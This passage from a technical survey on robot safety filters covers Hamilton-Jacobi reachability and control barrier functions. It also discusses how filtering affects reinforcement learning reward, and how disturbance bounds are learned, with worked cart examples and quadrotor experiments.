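where g is the margin function and γ is the permitted rate. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary safety value function. With a positive γ, later margins count for more than their actual size. B is then the largest number for which some controller can keep the margin at or above B·e^(−γt) at every time t.

When the cart is 6 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, V is 2 m and B is 6 m. Full braking stops the cart after 2 seconds, 2 m from the wall, and its distance from the wall never falls below 6·e^(−t) m. If the cart starts 4 m from the wall at the same speed, it can only just stop in time, and both B and V are zero.

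Tonkens and Herbert (2022) summarise this construction's guarantees in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. For every γ, the states with B ≥ 0 are exactly the maximal safe set. If the filter enforces Ḃ ≥ −γB with the same γ, some allowed action satisfies this condition wherever B has a gradient. One computation therefore gives the engineer both the maximal safe set and a usable CBF condition, but it still needs a grid.

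Using the same γ for the computation and the filter doesn't necessarily make the control smooth. At 6 m and 4 m/s, B equals the present distance, so the condition only requires v to be at most 6 m/s, and the filter allows any action. After two steps of full acceleration, B has fallen to about 2.7 m, while the present distance is 5.16 m. Wherever B is below the present margin, its equation leaves no slack in the condition, and for the cart only full braking satisfies it. This filter therefore brakes just as suddenly as the switching filter.

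The filter corrects gradually only if it lets the function decrease faster than the computation allowed. Tonkens and Herbert prove that this preserves safety. Their method computes the function with γ = 0, which is ordinary HJ reachability, and then runs the filter with γ = 5, which is the same as using V with α(h) = 5h.

Dallas and colleagues used a barrier-value function to assist a driver in a race car at the limits of its grip. The model had eight state variables, too many for a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate the function. They added γ to the state as a variable that never changes, which let them adjust how early the filter intervenes. The computation took around 3 milliseconds.

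If a system enters the failure set and cannot leave, the growing weight e^(γt) makes B fall without limit as the horizon lengthens. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) instead considers which states the system can reach from given starting states, and obtains a value function that satisfies the CBF condition and stays bounded and continuous.

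### Refining a candidate

An engineer who already has a plausible CBF h can use it, instead of an old value function, to warm-start an HJ computation. Tonkens and Herbert call this method refineCBF.

The rule v ≤ p from the previous section is a candidate that needs refining. Written as h = p − v, it is too strict when the cart approaches at less than 4 m/s and unsafe above that speed. At 1 m and 1.5 m/s, h is −0.5, although the cart can stop with 0.44 m to spare. At 10 m and 8 m/s, h is 2, although the cart needs 16 m to stop. The recursion corrects both errors and ends at p − v²/4 for an approaching cart. Starting from h, it needs a horizon of 0.35 seconds to classify the second state as unsafe. Starting from the distance p, it would need 1.55 seconds, which is the time until the cart hits the wall.

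Tonkens and Herbert prove that, during the computation, the value of a state never exceeds the larger of its candidate value and its true value V. This has two consequences:

- If the candidate's set is safe, every intermediate set contains only states from which the system can avoid failure.
- If the candidate's set contains the whole maximal safe set, the intermediate sets can only shrink toward it.

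A robot can therefore start with a cautious CBF and use the improved versions while the computation is still running. An ordinary HJ computation does not allow this because its intermediate values are too high. Like any warm start, the refinement gives a safe set once it has converged. But if the candidate CBF was unsafe, an unfinished refinement may also be unsafe, and it guarantees only that the robot can avoid failure over the time horizon computed so far.

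They tested the method on four simulated systems. In the first, a car with a desired speed of 24 m/s followed a slower one. The candidate function came from a stopping formula that left out air resistance and friction. Both help a car brake, so the formula was safe but too cautious at high speed. The refined function let the car hold its desired speed for longer.

For a car that can only steer, the candidate was an ellipse around a polygonal obstacle, which depended only on position, so the steering did not appear in its first derivative. The refined function also depended on the heading, and an ordinary CBF filter could use it to steer the car around the obstacle to its goal. For a drone between a floor and a ceiling, a candidate based on a linear model was unsafe in one task and hindered the drone in another, while the refined function avoided both problems. To make the grid smaller, the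 authors left out two of the drone model's six variables, the horizontal position and speed. On an inverted pendulum, they turned a backup CBF, which normally requires a simulation at every step, into a stored function and then enlarged its safe set.

### Functions with kinks

The definition of a CBF requires a continuous gradient, but a safety value function V can have kinks. These kinks can matter even though V usually has a gradient almost everywhere, because a function can satisfy the CBF condition almost everywhere and still fail to protect the system.

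The crane with a shared power supply shows how. If h is the smaller of the value functions for its two directions, then h depends only on the more urgent direction wherever the two values differ. The power supply can deliver full braking in that direction, so the CBF condition holds. The only exceptions are states where the two values are equal, which form a thin surface in the state space. Yet a crane 4 m from both walls and moving toward each at 4 m/s has h = 0 and will hit at least one of them.

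*Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) gives a condition for kinks that is strict enough to exclude such cases. The gradient of every smooth function that touches h from above at the kink must satisfy the CBF condition there.

How demanding this condition is depends on the shape of the kink in h. The crane's h has a ridge where the two value functions meet, and smooth functions can touch a ridge from above with many different slopes. If the dynamics are linear in the action and the set of actions is convex, the condition therefore requires a single action that is good enough for both sides of the ridge. The crane has no such action near the boundary, so its h does not satisfy the condition.

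No smooth function can touch a sharp valley in V from above, so there is nothing to check there. A car that can escape an obstacle equally well by turning left or right is in such a valley, because V is the better of the two turns' values and the two are equal. An ordinary CBF filter may still have trouble in this state. If it estimates the gradient from grid points on both sides of the valley, the two slopes cancel and steering seems to have no effect.

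Hirsch and colleagues prove that a continuous function passes their test if and only if it gives the guarantee that makes CBFs useful. For α(h) = c·h, the guarantee is that from every state with h > 0, and for any given fraction such as 99.9%, some choice of actions keeps h above that fraction of h(0)·e^(−ct) for all time. They also prove that the functions that pass are exactly those that a barrier-value computation leaves unchanged. An engineer can therefore test a candidate with kinks by using it as the margin function and checking whether the computation lowers its values.

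This result lets engineers certify more safe sets. According to Hirsch and colleagues, no ordinary CBF can certify the inside of a square, but a function with kinks can. The pointwise maximum of two viscosity CBFs for the same α is also a viscosity CBF, so an engineer can merge two safe sets. The pointwise minimum may not be one, as the crane example shows. The theory covers systems without disturbances, and it proves that suitable actions exist but gives no formula for choosing them at a kink. The paper also leaves for future work a precise proof that the long-horizon limit of a barrier-value computation is a viscosity CBF.

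Engineers can also avoid kinks by approximating the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues describe an early combination of the two methods that used sum-of-squares programming to fit a smooth piecewise polynomial to the safe set computed by HJ reachability, then used that polynomial as the CBF.

### Maximal robust CBFs

In discrete time, the difficulty with kinks disappears, because the filter compares values of V and doesn't need its gradient. Oh and colleagues use this to turn the value function into a CBF that includes disturbances and protects the entire maximal safe set. They define the value of an action u under a disturbance d as

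Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

and the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

Here β is a strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. It generalises the factor 1 − q from the discrete-time CBF condition. For β(r) = 0.9r, the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s may lose at most a tenth of its 2 m of spare distance in a 0.1 s step, so it must brake at about 1 m/s².

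The proof starts from a state x in the maximal safe set, where the recursion for V guarantees that the safest action has a worst-case Q equal to V(x). Since β(V(x)) is at most V(x), this action satisfies the condition. Any action that satisfies the condition leads to a state with V ≥ β(V(x)) ≥ 0. That state is also in the maximal safe set, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The dynamics don't have to be linear in the action, and the filter needs no formula for them once it has V and Q. But the optimisation may no longer be a quadratic program. For large systems, Oh and colleagues learn V and Q by adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one neural network controls the system while another chooses disturbances to make it fail. The proof applies only to the exact functions, not to learned approximations of them.

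### Direct comparisons

Few experiments have compared the two methods on the same task. Li simulated a car that drives at a constant speed of 1, can turn at up to 3 radians per second, and has to pass a round obstacle of radius 2 to reach a goal on the other side. Both methods succeeded, but the test was easy: the car could turn in a circle of radius 0.33, and Li left out disturbances because the classical CBF approach does not handle them. The report describes one run per method and does not measure how much each filter changed the actions.

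Oh and colleagues compared safe sets on an inverted pendulum with a disturbing force. The set from their learned CBF almost matched the maximal safe set, computed on a grid, and was considerably larger than the sets from two handmade functions. They started 20 runs near the boundary of each set and applied the worst disturbances they could compute for each filter. Every run was safe, including those with a handmade function that was not a valid CBF under the torque limits, so this test showed a difference in how much the filters permitted but not in their safety.

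The same paper compares the two kinds of intervention on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 36 state variables. The robot had to walk across a map while a learned adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if a monitored corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the results were:

| Filter | Safe trials |
|---|---|
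| None | 16% |
| Switching | 38% |
| Learned CBF | 100% |

The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot often made little progress.

The switching filter would also have been safe with an exact value function, so the difference largely reflects how well each filter tolerates errors in a learned one. A switching filter intervenes only when V is almost zero, where even a small overestimate can cause a safety violation, while a CBF filter intervenes when there is still room for error. A buffer would give a switching filter some of the same protection, but the switching filter in this comparison had a threshold of zero. Oh and colleagues also trained an additional disturbance policy for the CBF filter, so the kind of intervention may not explain the whole difference.

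Wabersich and colleagues measured how much each filter changed the proposed actions by adding up the difference between the proposed and applied torque over a whole run. The run began with six seconds of the signal that had made their switching filter chatter, and then a stabilising controller took over for four seconds. HJ reachability and a predictive filter that looked 20 steps ahead had the largest safe sets and changed the torque least. The simple switching filter, which had a small safe set, and a predictive filter that looked only two steps ahead changed it most. On this task, a larger safe set therefore mattered more than a smoother intervention.

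They also computed the ideal filter, which would have to know the entire signal in advance. It did far better than the others, whose results were fairly similar by comparison. It overrode the signal during the first 1.8 seconds, which put the pendulum in a position where the remaining 8.2 seconds were safe without correction.

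## What the filter does to learning and reward

A safety filter can protect any learning algorithm, but it also changes what the algorithm experiences. If the cart's task policy proposes full acceleration and the filter brakes instead, the learner never observes what full acceleration would have done. Many researchers therefore expect filters to slow learning and lower the reward the learner can eventually reach. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control* that switching to backup controllers restricts exploration too much. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) worry in *CBF-RL* that a filter can keep a humanoid robot from discovering new or efficient ways to move. A task policy that doesn't account for the filter may also keep proposing unsafe actions, which lowers reward and can cause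 chatter.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not lower the final reward. If the filter is least-restrictive, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

### Two problems with the same solution

The theorem compares two learning problems. In the safe problem, the engineer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those with zero probability of ever entering a failure state. Such a policy can take only safe actions, which are those whose possible next states all lie in the maximal safe set.

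In the filtered environment, the learner may propose any action u. The filter turns it into φ(x, u), and the learner receives the reward and next state that result from executing φ(x, u). To the learner, the filter is therefore part of the environment's dynamics. For example, proposing to accelerate near the wall may slow the cart down.

Let W(x) be the highest expected total reward from state x. (V remains the safety value function.) Each problem has a Bellman equation, which expresses W in terms of the next reward and the value of the next state x′:

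- Safe problem: W(x) = max over safe actions u of { r(x, u) + γ·E[W(x′)] }
- Filtered environment: W(x) = max over all actions u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ·E[W(x′)] }

In these equations, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the disturbances. A least-restrictive filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so as u runs through all actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore maximize the same quantity over the same set of actions, so they are the same equation.

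This equation has only one solution, because inserting two different guesses for W on the right-hand side gives two results that differ by at most γ times as much as the guesses did. The best attainable reward is therefore the same in both problems, from every state in the maximal safe set.

For the cart at 4.5 m and 4 m/s, with a check every 0.1 s, the safe actions range from full braking to an acceleration of just under 0.5 m/s². In the filtered environment, the learner can also propose 1 or 2 m/s², but the filter replaces these with an action the learner could have proposed directly. The learner therefore has the same options as if it could propose only safe actions.

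The result also covers nearly optimal policies. A policy that falls at most ε short of the optimum in the filtered environment executes the same actions and receives the same rewards at deployment, so it also falls at most ε short of the best safe policy. Because the filtered environment is an ordinary learning problem, any algorithm that provably converges on such problems also converges here.

### When the theorem applies

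The filter must protect the maximal safe set exactly, and training must start inside it. The learner also has to try enough actions in enough states, just as it would have to without a filter. The theorem describes where learning ends up if it converges, but Oh and colleagues leave open how long convergence takes.

The environment and the filter must not change over time. If an engineer enlarges the safe set halfway through training, the learner faces a new problem and has to adapt. The filter's output must also depend only on the state and the proposed action. Some override controllers stay in control for a minimum time to reduce chatter, which breaks this rule unless the state includes the time since the controller took over.

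Finally, the policy needs the same filter during training and at deployment, although it doesn't need information about how the filter works. Suppose a robot's shortest route leads through a gap that it cannot pass safely. A policy trained without a filter may head for the gap, and if the engineer adds the filter afterwards, the robot may stand in front of the gap forever. A policy trained with the filter would have received no reward there and could have learned to take another route.

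### The price of caution

The same proof covers overly cautious filters. With such a filter, the learner finds the best policy among those that use only actions the filter can produce. If the best safe policy uses an action the filter always blocks, the learner loses reward that more training cannot recover.

A safe set that is too small can reduce the reward a robot earns, but the set's size is a poor guide to how much. Suppose a delivery robot can circulate on two routes. The better route earns 1 point per step and lies in the maximal safe set, but it passes through states that the computed set leaves out. The other route lies inside the computed set and earns 0.8 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the better route is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points and the other is worth 8, so restricting the robot to the computed set reduces its total reward by a fifth. If both routes lay inside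 the computed set, the same filter might not reduce the reward at all, however many other states the set left out.

A CBF filter can reduce reward even if its safe set is maximal, because it also alters safe actions. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s towards a wall 6 m away and earns a reward for reaching a switch 10 cm in front of the wall. Under a least-restrictive filter, it can accelerate for about a quarter of a second, then brake fully, and reach the switch after 2.2 seconds. A CBF filter with α(h) = h, where h is the spare distance, keeps h at or above 2·e^(−t) metres after t seconds. The cart's distance from the wall is never less than its spare distance, so it needs at least 3.0 seconds to reach the switch. If the switch were 1 cm from the wall, the cart would need 2.4 seconds under the least-restrictive filter and at least 5.3 seconds under the CBF filter.

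### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, using a simulated robot with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, its reward increased with its speed along a circle inside such a wall. Crossing the wall or hitting a pillar counted as a violation.

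One experiment compared two filters that used the same learned override policy. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of the safety value function. The rollout-based filter used simulation, like model predictive shielding, and allowed an action if the simulated robot nearly stopped within 100 steps. This filter is valid because a stationary robot is safe in these tasks.

The Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm trained the task policies under both filters. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where every violation ended the episode and so cut off future reward. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds.

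The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both baselines. Both filtered learners finished with at least as much reward as the baselines. On the Circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter converged fastest and reached a clearly higher reward than all the others. CPO learned much more slowly. Given more time, it caught up on the Goal task, but on the Circle task it stayed below the learner with the rollout-based filter.

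Every safe policy was also available to unfiltered SAC, so the filter raised reward on the Circle task by making a good policy easier to find. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered learner often hits the wall when it tries to drive fast, whereas the filter concentrates the learner's experience on useful runs. The effect was smaller on the Goal task, where the direct route is often clear. The filter did not hinder exploration, at least on these tasks.

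The experiment supports the theorem only indirectly, because neither filter was exactly least-restrictive. The value-based filter's results are also somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters tried several thresholds and chose the one with the highest return and the fewest violations for each task (0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle). An engineer cannot tune the threshold this way on a robot that must never crash, because the method requires counting crashes.

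The violation counts also start only when the task policy begins training. By then, the override policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 steps for the Goal policy and 150,000 for the Circle policy. The extra training may be worthwhile, because the same filter can serve any number of tasks if the robot and the failure set stay the same.

### Which action the learner should be credited with

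After each step, a learning algorithm typically records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter intervenes, the algorithm could record either the proposed action or the executed one.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm records the proposed action. If the policy proposes full acceleration near the wall and a switching filter brakes instead, the algorithm records that full acceleration slowed the cart down. This is true in the filtered environment but false for the cart itself. If the algorithm records the executed action, it correctly learns the effect of braking. However, many algorithms adjust a policy by making successful actions more likely, and here the policy did not choose to brake.

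Cheng and colleagues proposed an early solution called RL-CBF. They give the example of a car whose policy proposes to drive into an obstacle while a CBF filter steers around it. An ordinary algorithm would start its next update from the policy that wanted to hit the obstacle. RL-CBF starts from what the car actually did, by adding the filter's past corrections to the policy. The action then has three parts:

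- the output of the learned policy
- the sum of the filter's corrections from earlier rounds of training, which a neural network approximates
- a new correction, which a quadratic program computes so that the total satisfies the CBF condition

The network makes the method practical, because computing the earlier corrections exactly would require storing every previous policy and solving one quadratic program for each. Errors in the network do not affect safety, since the last correction applies to the total, but they can affect the reward. Cheng and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance can drop from one round to the next, but this limit may not hold once the network replaces the exact sum.

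The first test of RL-CBF used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The method estimated the remaining model error during training, using the Gaussian-process bounds described in "When the model of the system is wrong". The pendulum never left the safe region, and the reward came close to the optimum within a few episodes. The filter held the pendulum near the edge of the region in the first round but no longer had to intervene by the last. Without a filter, the same two learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, often let the pendulum leave the region and learned less reliably.

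The second test used a chain of five cars on a straight road. The learner controlled the fourth car and had to save fuel in congested traffic while staying at least 2 m from its neighbours. It had only a crude model of its own car and an inaccurate one of the drivers in front and behind. There were no safety violations with RL-CBF, but almost all runs without a filter had collisions, even late in training. TRPO with RL-CBF also learned faster than TRPO alone. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without RL-CBF, but it stayed safe with the filter.

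These experiments provide little evidence on the question of credit. RL-CBF differed from the baselines in having a filter and a learned model and in how it updated the policy, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences made learning faster.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train with a minimal-change filter. Both use a critic, a network that predicts future reward and guides policy updates.

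If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from data. The learning algorithm needs no changes. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. This requires differentiating the filter's optimisation problem at every update.

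In theory, the best attainable reward is the same in both arrangements. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, such as A2C, the individual updates are also identical. For algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3, the updates differ, and both arrangements suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one.

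With the cart again at 4.5 m and 4 m/s, a minimal-change filter turns every proposal between about 0.5 and 2 m/s² into the same acceleration of just under 0.5 m/s². If the best action is to brake gently but the policy proposes 2 m/s², lowering the proposal to 1.9 m/s² would change nothing. Even a perfectly accurate critic of proposed actions therefore provides no gradient there to move the policy toward braking.

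If the filter is part of the policy, the critic may correctly assign braking a higher value, but the policy can't learn from this because a small change in the proposed action does not change the executed action. With several action variables, the policy loses only the part of the learning signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions, and it can still improve along the boundary.

The problem is usually worse when the filter is treated as part of the policy, because the missing part of the signal is then exactly zero whenever the filter intervenes. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, errors in the learned critic can give the policy a nonzero gradient even where the true values are flat.

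In both arrangements, the designer can penalise the filter's corrections as a remedy. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer can reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the square of the correction's size. If it is part of the policy, the designer can penalise the correction directly in the policy update, which moves proposed actions to the boundary of the set of safe actions but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties and can also move the policy away from the boundary.

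They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table below shows average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it shows the best result over four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With better remedy |
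|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on three of the four tasks, and several training runs with the filter in the policy did not converge. With remedies, putting the filter in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment, but training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one arrangement is better.

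The quadrotor results show how far a learner can remain from the optimum that the theorem guarantees. As part of the environment, the filter intervened on average 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest penalty, which also gave a higher return. The unpenalised learner had evidently settled on a suboptimal policy that depended on constant correction.

In principle, penalizing interventions does not lower the best attainable reward if the filter passes safe actions unchanged. For every policy that relies on corrections, another policy proposes the corrected actions itself, earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. In practice, the penalty can disrupt learning. With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. On the navigation task, a weight of 0.5 lowered A2C's return from −19 to −41 and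 increased interventions from 57 to 97 per episode. Engineers therefore have to tune the weight for each task, and may be better off without a penalty if they don't have time to tune it.

### Removing the filter after training

Some engineers want to use a filter only during training, because the deployed robot may lack the computing power to run it or have sensors too noisy for it to work well. A policy trained this way may earn a high reward and still be unsafe without the filter.

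In the filtered environment, a policy that brakes in front of the wall can earn exactly the same reward as one that proposes full acceleration and relies on the filter to brake. By the optimality theorem, both can be optimal, so the reward doesn't favour learning to brake without the filter.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a plane with obstacles. Some policies trained with a CBF filter, some with an additional reward term, and some with both. The reward term penalised proposals that violated the CBF condition, as well as the distance between the proposed and the corrected action. The success rates over 1,000 random test environments were:

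| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with the filter failed in most environments once the filter was removed. It did worse than the policy trained without a filter, presumably because the unfiltered policy had experienced collisions.

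With both the filter and the reward term, the policy kept most of its performance. The reward term seems to account for most of this, since it achieved almost the same result without the filter. The combination had a clearer advantage when random errors affected the robot's motion, with 91.7% against 87.6%. It also avoided collisions during training, which the reward term alone did not.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran them without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, whereas with a policy trained without their method it caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations are impressive for such a complex machine, but they don't provide a failure rate. In the simulated navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%,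 which would be far too high if failure meant a serious accident.

In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on the filter in a small arena with one obstacle. Their simulated robot lost points while it was inside the obstacle, but the episode continued. A policy trained with a CBF filter learned to reach the goal from everywhere. When they switched the filter off, the policy drove the robot straight through the obstacle. The critic had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle, which the filter had kept the policy from visiting during training.

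In this experiment, a reward term that penalised deviations from the filter's action did not help, and the robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. Yang and colleagues may have got a different result because their robot earned points for every bit of progress, while the robot in the arena earned points only at the goal and could lose many on the way. A reward term can apparently teach caution to a robot that can learn the task, but it can't replace the filter for a robot that needs help learning it.

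Guerrier and colleagues succeeded by fading the filter out during training. Near the obstacle, the robot executed a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's, and the filter's weight fell to zero as training went on. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle. By the end of training, it earned close to the maximum reward without a filter across ten random seeds. It had also learned to drive out of the obstacle after a collision, and it transferred to a real four-wheeled robot. But this method gives up the safety guarantee during training, because the policy learns about the obstacle by hitting it. It therefore suits training in simulation and is of little use to a robot that has to learn on real hardware.

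Another option is to do without a separate filter from the start. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy for both the task and safety. Roughly, the method caps the value of each action at a scaled safety value of the policy, so that no reward can make a dangerous action attractive. The paper proves that, for finite models and under further assumptions, the learned values converge to those of the best safe policy.

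In tests on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances, the proposed policy had almost no violations. It also had a higher return than a baseline with a least-restrictive filter on 10 of the tasks. For a hopping robot, the average return was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the baseline. The optimality theorem compares optimal policies under an exact filter, and any filter for robots of this size is an approximation, so the results don't contradict the theorem. The results do suggest that the gap between theory and practice can be large.

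With neural networks, the joint policy loses its safety proof, and the engineer has to tune the scale of the safety value by trial and error. A new task also requires training a new joint policy, while a filter can stay as it is.

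## When the model of the system is wrong

Every guarantee so far depends on a disturbance bound that somebody has to choose. Suppose an engineer computed the cart's safe set for disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s², but the track slopes toward the wall and the real disturbance is a steady 0.8 m/s². At 4 m/s, the filter treats the cart as safe until it is 5.33 m from the wall. The slope leaves only 1.2 m/s² of braking, so the cart needs 6.67 m to stop. If the filter first brakes at 5.33 m, the cart hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

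A wider bound would have prevented the crash, but it also shrinks the safe set. The distance the cart needs grows rapidly as the bound approaches the strength of the brakes:

| Disturbance bound | Distance needed at 4 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 5.33 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 6.67 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 16 m |
| 1.9 m/s² | 80 m |
| 2 m/s² | No distance is enough |

A constant buffer is a poor substitute for the right bound because the buffer needed grows with speed. On the slope, the computed value p − v²/3 falls by 0.2 m for every metre the cart travels under full braking. A stop from 4 m/s therefore needs a buffer of 1.33 m, while a stop from 8 m/s needs 5.33 m.

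The falling value is also evidence that the bound is wrong, because V could not fall under full braking if the bound were correct. This warning appears while the cart is still metres from the wall. Fisac and colleagues' framework uses measurements of this kind both to choose the bound and to check it during operation.

### Estimating the disturbance from data

The framework treats the disturbance as a fixed but unknown function d(x) of the state. Whenever the robot moves, the software compares the measured acceleration with the model's prediction, and the difference is a noisy measurement of d in that state. If the model predicts that the cart will decelerate at 2 m/s² but it decelerates at only 1.2 m/s², then d is about 0.8 m/s² in that state.

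To estimate d in states the robot has not visited, Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It gives every state a mean and a standard deviation for d. The engineer also chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of d in two states are correlated, usually less the further apart the states are. Each new measurement then changes the mean d̄(x) and the standard deviation σ(x), most strongly in nearby states. The disturbance bound in state x is the interval

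d̄(x) − zσ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ d̄(x) + zσ(x)

where z sets the probability that the interval contains d(x). For 95%, z is 1.96.

Suppose the engineer starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² everywhere. The cart then measures 0.8 m/s² in one state, with a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The 95% intervals become:

| State | Interval for d (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Where the cart took the measurement | 0.58 to 0.96 |
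| Nearby, with a correlation of 0.5 | −0.47 to 1.24 |
| Far away | −0.98 to 0.98 |

In the nearby state, the upper limit has risen from 0.98 to 1.24, so new data can make the safe set smaller as well as larger.

An HJ solver then recomputes the safety value function, using the interval at each grid point as the disturbance bound there. The computation can take seconds or minutes, or may have to wait until after the flight, so the robot collects measurements in batches and keeps using the old safe set in the meantime.

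### One correct level is enough

Between these updates, the Gaussian process can still incorporate new measurements, which may show that the old bound is unreliable. The override controller therefore acts when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set or when confidence in the bound falls below a threshold.

The bound only has to be correct on one level of V. A system with V = 2 cannot fail without passing through V = 1, and if the bound holds in every state where V = 1, the safest actions can stop the system there.

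The global test therefore computes, for the current state x, the probability that the bound is correct on at least one entire level between 0 and V(x). If the probability drops to a threshold such as 90%, the override controller takes over, and the system then stays safe for all time with at least that probability. But each level contains infinitely many states, and the bound must hold in all of them together, so in practice one can only check a sample. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods could handle joint probabilities for about 25 points. They suggest testing about 25 points on each level separately and using the most reliable level, but even this may be too slow for a robot's on-board computer.

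The practical alternative is a local test, which uses a single formula to compute only the probability that the bound is correct in the current state. When this probability falls below the threshold, the override controller acts. The probability that it then keeps V from decreasing at that moment is at least the threshold.

The local test guarantees less because it does not look ahead. Suppose the floor is dry under the cart but wet for the last 3 m before the wall. The test can pass all the way to the wet patch, and by the time measurements show the weaker braking, the cart may no longer have room to stop. The global test would at least include the states on the wet patch, where the lack of data lowers confidence. But if one entire level below the current value is correct, the local test still provides the full guarantee.

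Choosing the threshold also involves a tradeoff. If the engineer used 95% intervals, the local probability is 95% in every state immediately after an update. A threshold of 94% would then trigger the override controller after small deviations, while a threshold of 50% would let the robot continue even when its bound is as likely to be wrong as right.

### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on two quadrotors in a room with a motion-capture system. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and failure meant touching the floor or the ceiling 2.8 m above it. When they used online validation, they applied the local test with 95% intervals.

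In the first experiment, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero. The safe set was fixed and allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The task was to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor immediately went into free fall, and the override controller applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the learner and the override controller at the boundary of the safe set. This slowed learning, because the algorithm needed data on the results of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the learner got the quadrotor to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target path. The override controller then acted only during steep descents.

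The second experiment added the updates and the online validation. The quadrotor began with the same cautious set and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 seconds of flight, the software fitted a Gaussian process to the data and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large, because the short flight had given a poor estimate of the disturbance. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the new bound, and the override controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second. With this set, the quadrotor returned to its task, and the local test triggered no more overrides.

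The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed set that allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor that pointed slightly upward. Without online validation, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With validation, the software detected the mismatch near the floor, and the override controller kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

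The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the first suspicious measurements came while there was still height to spare. A disturbance that began abruptly would have given less warning. The experiments were also individual flights, so they show that the local test can work in practice but not how often it would fail.

### Errors that depend on the action

In these experiments, the estimated disturbance depended only on the state, but some errors also depend on the action. A wet floor that halves the cart's braking causes an error of 1 m/s² under full braking and none while the cart coasts. If the cart has only coasted so far, the Gaussian process will estimate with high confidence that the disturbance is close to zero, and the error will not show up until the filter applies the brakes.

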